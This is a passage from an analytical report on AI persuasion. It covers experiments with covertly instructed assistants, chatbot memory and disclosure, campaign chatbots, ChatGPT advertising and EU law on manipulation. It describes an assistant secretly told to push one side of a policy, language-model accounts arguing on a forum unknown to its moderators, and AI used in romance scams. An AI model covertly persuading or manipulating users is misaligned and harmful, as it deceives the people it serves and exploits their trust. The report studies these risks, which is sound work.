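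| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Increase in feeling that it was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is statistically significant only under the one-sided test that the researchers registered in advance. Under a two-sided test it is right at the threshold, and the true change in the vote, estimated at 1 point, could easily be zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no clear effect in any week. They also showed no sign of the effect growing, as it should have if repetition made the assistant steadily more persuasive. The experiment is stronger evidence that any effect was small than that an effect existed.

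### Why the covert effect was so small

Part of the reason is that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then changed the assistant for all three groups, adding an economics story to its daily news digest and suggesting financial topics on its home page. This raised the share to 60 percent by the end of the study. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

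The assistant sometimes hedged, so a mention did not always amount to an argument. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who heard an argument because of the instruction. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't hear such an argument.

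The open conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert campaign, and would still have been about five times as effective if everyone had heard the covert argument. Lack of opportunity therefore explains only a factor of two in this gap.

The covert arguments were also much shorter. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the open conversation. In the UK trial, models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and a couple of sentences leave little room for such claims or for answering an objection.

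Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people had heard the covert argument weeks before the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of that survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. The team did this analysis after seeing the results, and people with recent openings may differ from the rest, but the pattern is what we would expect if the effect fades.

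In a pilot on the same assistant before the main experiment, such an effect faded within weeks. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly instructed it to argue to a random half that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

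If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.21 after three weeks and 0.06 after nine. Effects also faded in other experiments, at different speeds. In the UK trial, more than a third of the effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026.

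The ten-to-one ratio therefore describes opinions on the day of the open conversation. Two months later, the effect of that conversation might be little larger than that of a covert campaign still running. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first, which would have helped settle this, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

They also argue that more exposure didn't increase the effect, but their comparison is too imprecise to show much. They predicted who would give the assistant the most openings for covert arguments by replaying people's earlier conversations. The top third then heard an average of 1.87 such arguments and the bottom third 0.78, yet the effect was no larger in the top third. If every argument had the same effect, one extra argument would add only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for the experiment to distinguish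 from zero.

### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues tested a single policy, which they chose because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. They expect smaller effects on more polarized issues or in a prominent election. The study also paid participants to keep talking to the assistant, and the added features steered them toward economic topics, so ordinary users would probably hear even fewer arguments.

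On the other hand, the assistant was very restrained. The researchers limited it to one mention per conversation, had a second model check whether each mention sounded natural, and deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. A less cautious company could have its assistant raise the subject more often, or train the model to be more persuasive instead of only giving it an instruction. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive content, which may have put some of them on guard.

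More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice. Even though the assistant's persuasion was restrained, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (about 0.11 standard deviations for each). But their trust in it did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as the control group, so their stated reluctance to keep using it is only weak evidence that a company would lose customers.

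Most importantly for this report, the experiment didn't test personalization. People in all three groups could supply a handoff document, so comparing the groups can't show whether those documents made the assistant more persuasive. The hidden instruction used one personal fact, the person's existing view, to decide which side the assistant took. It didn't tell the assistant to use anything else it knew about the person when choosing an argument. In the heart-rate study, a model that was given personal data but not told to use it hardly adapted to it.

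The experiment also didn't compare a familiar assistant with an unfamiliar one. The open argument came from a chatbot in the survey that participants hadn't used before. Nobody had an open argument about basic income with the assistant they had been using for months, so the experiment can't show whether that would have moved them by more than 0.36 standard deviations. People who trusted the assistant before the covert phase seemed to move more than those who didn't (0.060 compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance.

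Researchers could test whether familiarity makes an assistant more persuasive by letting people use one for several months and then having everyone argue about the same topic. A random third would argue with their usual assistant, a third with the same assistant after its memory of them was erased, and a third with a new assistant. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of what the assistant remembers about the user, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of trust and habit.

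### Five days with a chatbot that knows you

*Tailored to you* reports a Google DeepMind experiment that varied what a chatbot knew. In the experiment, 992 people talked with the chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. The topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, updated every day. The survey version received a description based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality, values and politics. The control version started afresh each day. The memory and survey versions had the same instructions on how to personalize, which included doing so subtly and using only relevant facts. People rated both as much more personalized than the control.

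Most of the changes over the week occurred in all three groups. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot, by an average of 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and found it more competent and useful. They also became more willing to act on its advice, by an average of 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. Personalization didn't speed up the growth in closeness or in ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness.

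Familiarity may not explain all of these trends. The topics seem to have come in the same order for everyone, starting with what makes a good relationship and moving on to boundaries, past hurts and a conversation the person had been putting off. People might find the later sessions deeper and more useful because of the topics. Random assignment keeps this from biasing the comparison between versions, but not the comparison between days.

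The table shows how the two personalized versions differed from the control.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act on advice, first session (1 to 7) | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Extra change in willingness per session | +0.02, could be chance | +0.05 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.12, could be chance | +0.17, could be chance |
| Plausible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.48 | +0.28, could be chance |
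| Extra change in personal disclosures per session | +0.10 | No clear difference |
| Extra change in how intimate people found the conversation, per session (1 to 7) | +0.04, could be chance | −0.01, could be chance |

Personalization made people less willing to take advice at first. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know things about someone before they have built rapport. That could explain the result for the survey version, but the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session. It differed from the control only in its instructions, so the drop probably came from how those instructions changed its replies, or from chance. The prompt's wording may have mattered more here than the personal facts.

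The survey version then gained on the control, but on these estimates it was still about 0.2 points behind on the last day. Neither version ever made people clearly more willing to follow advice than a chatbot that knew nothing about them.

The suggestions in the table come from a final task that measured what people did. They listed uses for a paperclip, with a bonus for each valid one, and could copy ideas from an assistant. Half of its ideas were impossible, such as using a paperclip to extend a wifi signal. People who had used the memory version copied about half a plausible idea more on average, but hardly any more impossible ones, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped judging its suggestions. The researchers examined many results without correcting for the number of tests, so the result for plausible ideas needs replication.

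People using the two versions also felt differently about asking other humans for advice. At the end of the week, the control group was more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert, by more than 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. This gap was smaller in the survey group, clearly so for experts, but the memory version made no clear difference to it. The researchers suggest that drawing on a large file of facts makes a chatbot seem more like a machine, while recalling yesterday's conversation makes it seem more like a person. If so, memory could give an assistant more influence by leaving people with fewer competing sources of advice, but the study didn't test this.

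### Four weeks with and without memory

A longer trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), also found that memory had little effect on how much people liked a chatbot. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults for short conversations with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. Half the participants talked about their emotional lives and half debated public policy. The researchers also gave the model summaries of earlier conversations for a random half of the participants, chosen independently of topic.

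People easily noticed the memory. Their average rating of whether the chatbot seemed to remember previous conversations was 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory didn't make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no effect on people's wellbeing. It did move people about 3 points on a 100-point scale toward seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool, and it made AI assistants in general seem about 4.5 points more conscious.

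The trial also varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship, for instance by expressing emotions or claiming to have had experiences. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it about 13 points more personalized. A chatbot can therefore make people feel known through its manner, without information about them.

### Does being known make people disclose more?

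These results are relevant to a possible feedback loop in which an assistant uses something a person has told it, the person feels understood and tells it more, and the assistant has more information about them for its next reply. If that information also made the assistant more persuasive, its influence would grow the longer someone used it. A company that sold advertising in its assistant would have a commercial reason to encourage this.

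Records of ordinary use fit the idea that people disclose more over time. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 825,000 exchanges from the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Early in the data, which begin in December 2022, 60 to 70 percent of participants disclosed personal information. The share later rose above 90 percent, and each person disclosed a wider variety of facts. When people treated ChatGPT as a companion, more than 35 percent of their turns contained personal information, compared with 18 to 20 percent when they used it as an adviser or assistant.

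But the rise could have happened without any loop. Over the same period, participants began asking about a wider range of subjects, including more about their health, and about half of the health conversations contained personal information. People who ask about a rash have to describe it, whether or not they feel that ChatGPT knows them. OpenAI also changed the underlying model during this time. Karnam and colleagues did not compare people who had ChatGPT's memory on with people who had it off, so it is unclear from the histories whether memory contributed.

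The Google DeepMind experiment did make that comparison, and it provides the best evidence for the first half of the loop. A model counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts about themselves that people shared. The count rose faster from day to day with memory than without it. Over the week, it averaged 3.34 per conversation with memory, about 10 percent more than the 3.04 without, but the difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance. The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences, which are more useful to a persuader than someone's age or job.

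People in the memory group didn't seem to notice that they were sharing more. They found their conversations no more intimate than the control group did, and said they had disclosed about as much overall. They may have shared more without sharing anything more sensitive. But if people underestimate how much they reveal, asking them is a poor way to find out what information an assistant has about them.

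It is less clear that feeling known caused the extra disclosure. People rated the survey version at least as personalized as the memory version, yet they didn't clearly disclose more to the survey version. A simpler explanation is that memory lets a conversation continue. If a user says she is dreading a phone call with her sister and the chatbot brings it up later, she is likely to say how it went. She would then disclose more without trusting the chatbot more, and a chatbot with a detailed file on her but no memory of earlier conversations would not have the same effect.

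There is even less evidence for the second half of the loop, in which a richer profile makes the assistant more persuasive. In the UK trial, using people's survey answers made models only slightly more persuasive. What people reveal over months may be more useful, but none of these long studies has reported whether it makes an assistant more persuasive. If the five-day result is typical, memory also enriches the profile fairly slowly, because people would have disclosed most of the same information to an assistant without memory.

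Some of the data needed to test this already exist. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults that includes their psychological profiles and measures of persuasion after each session. Researchers could use it to check whether people who disclose more also change their minds more, though those people may differ in other ways. Kirk and colleagues have data better suited to the question, because they randomly assigned which participants had a chatbot with memory. Their participants also had weekly discussions with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The team has left those results for a separate paper, which could show directly whether a chatbot that remembers people is better at persuading them.

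## How much influence could it give at scale?

Giving a chatbot a profile of each voter would add very little to a mass campaign, because few people would talk to the chatbot. If a million people saw an invitation to chat, about 9,000 would accept, and five weeks later about 440 would still support the campaign's position because of the chat. Profiles would add about 22 people to that total. Companies that run popular assistants don't have this limit, since huge numbers of people already talk to their products.

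### From a million people to a few hundred

The number of people a campaign persuades is a product of five factors:

people persuaded = people reached × share who have a conversation × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts × (1 + proportional gain from personalization)

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for most of these. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, argued to American survey participants that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points right after the conversation and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

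Chen and colleagues also tested how hard it is to start such conversations outside a survey. They bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two statements to the chatbot.

| Step | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the invitation | | 1,000,000 |
| Write at least two statements to the chatbot | 0.88% | 8,845 |
| Support the policy because of the conversation | 13 pp | 1,150 |
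| Still do so five weeks later | 5 pp | 442 |
| Added by giving the model a profile | 5% more | 22 |

The last row uses the gain from the UK trial, where a profile added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. This assumes the gain fades at the same rate as the rest of the effect.

Doubling any factor doubles the total, but some factors can increase much more than others. If nobody's opinion drifted back, the total would be 2.6 times as high. If everyone who saw the ad had a conversation, it would be 113 times as high. If a profile made the chatbot 50 percent more persuasive, ten times the UK estimate, the campaign would gain about 220 people. It would gain twice that if twice as many people agreed to chat.

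Political texting gets similar response rates. A chatbot texted 1.1 million Wisconsin voters in 2026, and just over 10,000 of them, or 0.9 percent, replied, as Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Vector Political, which runs AI texting for campaigns, said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (Javaid, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026).

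The figure of 442 is probably too high for the models tested. Chen and colleagues assumed that people who respond to an ad are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants, but their transcripts suggested that the survey participants engaged more. Newer models may be more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven of them shifted attitudes more than standard campaign ads, whereas Claude 3.5 and 3.7 had shown no advantage over human-made videos. But even a model twice as persuasive would persuade fewer than one in a thousand people who saw the invitation.

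Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. This comparison depends heavily on how much of a video's effect in a survey, where people have to watch it, would remain when it ran as an ad on YouTube. They asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14 percent and whose lowest was 1 percent. The $100 figure uses the lowest answer, and with the median, video ads would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot's effect may shrink less outside a survey than the video's, since people who choose to chat are presumably paying attention, but Chen and colleagues assumed it would not shrink at all.

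### AI against champion debaters

A campaign that can't reach more people could try to persuade more of those it does reach. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) notes that reviews of older experiments had found models about as persuasive as people. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a much harder test covering 18,978 conversations.

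In the first three of its four studies, British participants discussed a policy position by text with an AI or a person, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The control group had a neutral chat with an AI.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
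| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their improvement of about 1 point could be due to chance.

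The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters (95 percent interval −1.7 to +1.6 points). The debaters may have been slower than they would be at work, because the platform didn't let them paste in prepared answers.

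Hackenburg and colleagues told the models in these studies to lead with information, and they don't describe giving the models profiles of the participants. If the models had no profiles, they beat champion debaters using only what people typed during the conversation, which would mean a model doesn't need a profile to out-persuade experts.

The result also fits the idea that a profile matters less when a message has room for many reasons. One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues offer for why making many claims is persuasive is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a person will find convincing. Researchers could test this by giving profiles to the slowed-down AI, which has room for fewer reasons.

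In the fourth study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The published description again mentions no profiles. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

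A model that only matched the best debaters at human speed would still be valuable to a mass campaign. The campaign could run thousands of copies at once, whereas a person can hold only one conversation at a time. But the conversations in the first three studies lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid for their time. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

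### Campaign texts

The Wisconsin chatbot is one of the best-documented uses of AI persuasion in an election. Defend Our Courts, which supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor, worked with the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The messages introduced the chatbot as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor. Convos trained the chatbot on her voting history, her policy positions and the election details voters asked about, according to Deseret News (2026).

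If each of the 10,000 replies had led to a conversation with a lasting effect of 5 points, the chatbot would have gained Taylor about 500 votes. This estimate is speculative, because the 5-point effect comes from a longer conversation about a policy, and some of the replies may have been a single line. Taylor won by a large margin, so even 500 votes are unlikely to have affected the outcome.

Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, Javaid reports, and by July it had about half that many. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The chatbots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. By late October, a growing number of midterm campaigns were experimenting with such chatbots, some to change voters' minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

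These reports document AI conversations and data collection at scale, but they don't establish that campaigns give their chatbots a file on each voter to argue from. In Wisconsin, the data determined who received a text. This may be the better use of a profile, since the number of people willing to talk is what limits total influence most.

Campaigns' messages are also short. Convos has its chatbots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. That resembles the slowed-down AI more than the version that beat the debaters. But Vector Political says that 10 to 20 percent of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts.

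### Covert operations and fraud

University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* reports that AI developers have documented attempts to use their models to produce political content at scale for influence operations. Covert operations now reportedly hold two-way text conversations with members of the public, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, whose evidence includes a September 2026 report by Anthropic. In the Zurich experiment, accounts run by language models argued on a large forum for months without its moderators knowing. None of this evidence measures how many opinions a real operation has changed.

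Older networks of fake accounts repeated one script. Schroeder et al. warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that a swarm of AI agents could instead maintain thousands of different personas that join a community, adapt to its replies and make a fringe view look like the consensus. The calculation for a million people doesn't cover this case, because a fake consensus could influence people who read a discussion without replying.

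Fraud is also different, because a scam can make money from very few victims. Suppose a scam fooled as many people as the campaign in the table persuaded, and each victim lost $1,000. The 442 victims would lose $442,000, and the 22 added by using profiles would lose another $22,000. Profiles may also help a fraudster much more than a campaign, since a message that mentions the victim's bank or grandchild is easier to believe. The political trials didn't test that kind of tailoring.

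In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, offered the company's model Claude for writing emotionally intelligent messages in romance scams. The charity experiment suggests that models could be good at this, since scammers also have to persuade strangers to give money. Victims might also not notice the lies. In the contest with the debaters, participants' sense that their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (r = 0.05).

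### Advertising in ChatGPT

Sellers can now reach people with ads based on what those people tell a chatbot. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and shows them below answers to adults on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses an ad using the current conversation. If the user has ad personalization on, it can also use past chats, stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. With personalization off, the system stops using other chats but still uses the current one.

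Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that ChatGPT's ad system uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction to decide which ad appears.

Advertisers can add their own data. The news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs to target the people on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). OpenAI replied that advertisers can target a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users, that they can't see who matched, and that OpenAI usually deletes the files within 24 hours. The Information reported that LiveRamp, a data company, was expanding its partnership with OpenAI to let advertisers target their own customers, according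 to Osmundson's *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (2026).

All of this personalizes the choice of ad and audience, which is different from having a model write a new argument for each person. But it could still be very effective. Someone who has just asked ChatGPT why his heating bill is so high is probably much more likely to click on an ad for heat pumps than a random Facebook user.

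In September 2026, OpenAI also announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", which let people talk to a business's own AI agent after clicking an ad (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). This setting is close to that of the experiments, since the agent has a goal and the person has chosen to talk to it. OpenAI says that a business sees only the messages a user sends it directly. If that rule applies to these agents, they would have to infer a person's profile from the conversation.

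OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and advertisers never see people's chats or memories. It doesn't accept political ads or place ads near conversations about politics or health. But WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes another approach, in which campaigns expand the question-and-answer pages and policy positions on their websites so that chatbots will repeat the material. The campaign writes one version for everyone, though the chatbot may adapt it to whoever is asking.

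The companies that run assistants could have far more influence than their advertisers, because they don't need to recruit anyone. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). In the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant, the estimated shift in a hypothetical vote was only 1 percentage point, and the true shift could easily have been zero. But a true shift of 1 point would mean 10,000 people for every million users, more than twenty times the total for the ad campaign.

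The fear is that a company would do this deliberately and secretly. The closest documented case is Grok's claims about South Africa, which were easy to notice.

### The case for worry

People who worry about AI persuasion point to its low cost. A campaign can now use AI to talk with far more voters than its volunteers could. Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that spreading misinformation was always possible, but doing it at scale while responding to events almost in real time used to be very difficult.

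Another concern is that only the voter and the campaign see a text conversation, so opponents and journalists can't rebut it as they can a television ad. A chatbot could promise a union member a higher minimum wage and tell a restaurant owner that it won't change. Neither Wisconsin Public Radio nor Javaid reports a campaign chatbot doing this.

Canvassers can also say different things on different doorsteps, and they leave no transcript. Text messages are easier to expose, since anyone who receives one can share it, as a recipient of the Wisconsin texts did. But a voter who receives a misleading promise may have no reason to share it, because she doesn't know her neighbor received a different one. Campaigns also have reasons to control their chatbots. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive groups, told Javaid that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific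 things" in the candidate's voice.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuasion could strengthen governments, corporations and campaigns that can already afford the best systems. Even if every side had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. An August 2025 essay in the online magazine Persuasion warns that AI labs are competing to collect details of their users' lives, including their deepest concerns and hopes.

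Cheap persuasion could also help the weaker side, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Ace Parsi, an underdog Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. The concern about suppliers remains, though, because Parsi and his opponent may depend on the same few companies.

### The case for doubt

Skeptics reply that attention is much scarcer than persuasive arguments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models can change people's minds but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says in an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, that people generally distrust political messages and find reasons to dismiss information they don't like.

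The low response rates support him, and they could fall further as more campaigns adopt the technology. A woman in Ohio told Javaid she received up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, whose organization helps Democrats with digital marketing, said such texts worked until campaigns overused them.

This argument is strongest for campaigns and other outsiders, which have to get people's attention for each conversation, and weaker for assistants, which already have it.

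Another skeptical argument is that opponents can use the same tools, so their efforts will partly cancel out. This requires both sides to adopt the tools at a similar pace. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one side would use AI much more and might gain a systematic advantage. Experts told Javaid that Republicans were adopting it faster, although the chatbots in Wisconsin and West Virginia were both used on behalf of their opponents. Efforts also can't cancel out when nobody argues the opposite case, as with scams, where victims don't usually get a second message explaining why they shouldn't pay.

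Skeptics also point out that there is little sign of large effects outside experiments. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect fears about AI to prove exaggerated, because most people will still consume little political news and opinion is hard to change durably at scale. They expect larger effects from AI making monitoring and content production easier for groups with few resources, and from states building their preferred narratives into models. Simon worries more that governments, parties and news organizations will erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly.

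The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than it seems, because effects of the size in the table would be nearly impossible to detect. If 0.9 percent of the people a campaign texts have a conversation, and each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect on everyone it texts is 0.045 points. To detect that reliably, researchers would have to survey and compare about 19 million people who got a text and 19 million who didn't, with each group several times the population of Wisconsin.

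A campaign could learn much more by randomizing people only after they reply, giving each person either a persuasive chatbot or one that only answers practical questions about voting. It would then need about 1,600 people per group to detect a 5-point difference. The Wisconsin chatbot received enough replies to fill both groups and a third, whose persuasive chatbot would also have each voter's profile, but a test of that size could detect only a large gain from personalization.

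## What does the law forbid?

Personalized persuasion is not illegal in itself in the European Union, the United States, China or the United Kingdom. The EU has the most detailed rules, but they mainly limit which facts a persuader may use and how much harm it may cause. An assistant that works out a European user's religion and uses it to persuade her will probably break data-protection law. It is much less likely to break the EU's ban on AI manipulation, which applies only when significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely.

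### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists prohibited practices. Two of them concern persuasion, and both bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) break the ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions, all of which must hold:

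1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

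Tailoring a message doesn't by itself meet the second condition. The guidelines say that ads personalized to someone's preferences are not inherently manipulative. As an example of personalized manipulation, they describe a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to a person's data and influences that person's choices "to a point of creating significant harm". Lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it.

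Manipulation can be illegal even if nobody intended it. A model may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated its answers higher during training when it used them. But the European Commission doesn't consider a technique purposefully manipulative if the behavior is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The third condition requires a substantial effect. In the UK political trial, a profile added only 0.43 points on average, which would make it hard to show that the profile distorted anyone's decision, although a few people could have been affected much more. Authorities normally ask how a system would affect an average member of the group it targets, but the guidelines let them consider a specific individual instead when the manipulation is highly personalized.

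The harm requirement excludes the most cases. The main types are physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and authorities also consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is. A vote changed by manipulation fits these categories poorly, although the guidelines sometimes count broader harm to society.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation". There must also be material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already find it harder to resist. The guidelines' examples include using AI to target people in poor postcodes with predatory loans.

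A "specific situation" includes extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, but not loneliness or a grievance, which anyone may experience. Exploiting loneliness or a grievance could still fall under the first ban.

Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines advise reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

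The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans have applied since December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendment left the two bans on manipulation and exploitation in place, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that it rolled back nothing already in force.

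A separate part of the Act, Article 50, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. It doesn't require a chatbot to reveal that it has a profile of the user or is trying to persuade them. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to meet the updated requirements, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

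### Data protection and inferred facts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance by predicting their interests or behavior. A company may profile people if it has a legal basis, such as their consent or a legitimate interest that their rights don't override.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies from processing some kinds of data, including health data and data that reveal religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a commercial chatbot, the most relevant exception is the person's explicit consent.

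Three rulings by the Court of Justice show that a fact can have this protection even if the person never stated it:

- In 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court considered a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online. Naming someone's spouse or partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied.
- In 2023, in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), it held that Article 9 can cover data about visits to websites that reveal sensitive facts. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.
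- In 2024, in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), it held that online orders for non-prescription medicines sold only by pharmacies are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else.

Guessing a person's traits can therefore break the law whether or not the guess is right. This matters because models make many mistakes when they infer traits from people's messages.

A broad reading of these rulings could make most long chat histories sensitive data, since a model could deduce someone's religion or health from them. The rulings apply less clearly to a model that adapts its wording to signs of someone's religion without recording a label. Researchers have found that simple classifiers can infer a person's traits from a model's internal activity, but no ruling has settled whether that activity counts as processing data that reveal those traits.

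Article 21 of the GDPR also gives people a right to object to the use of their personal data. If they object to direct marketing, the company must stop using their data for it, including for any related profiling. For other processing based on legitimate interests, the company may continue if it can show compelling grounds.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice applied it to a credit score that lenders relied on heavily. Most persuasive messages have no comparable effect. EU data-protection authorities say the same of typical targeted ads, but add that ads using knowledge of someone's vulnerabilities may be an exception.

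### Proposed changes to the GDPR

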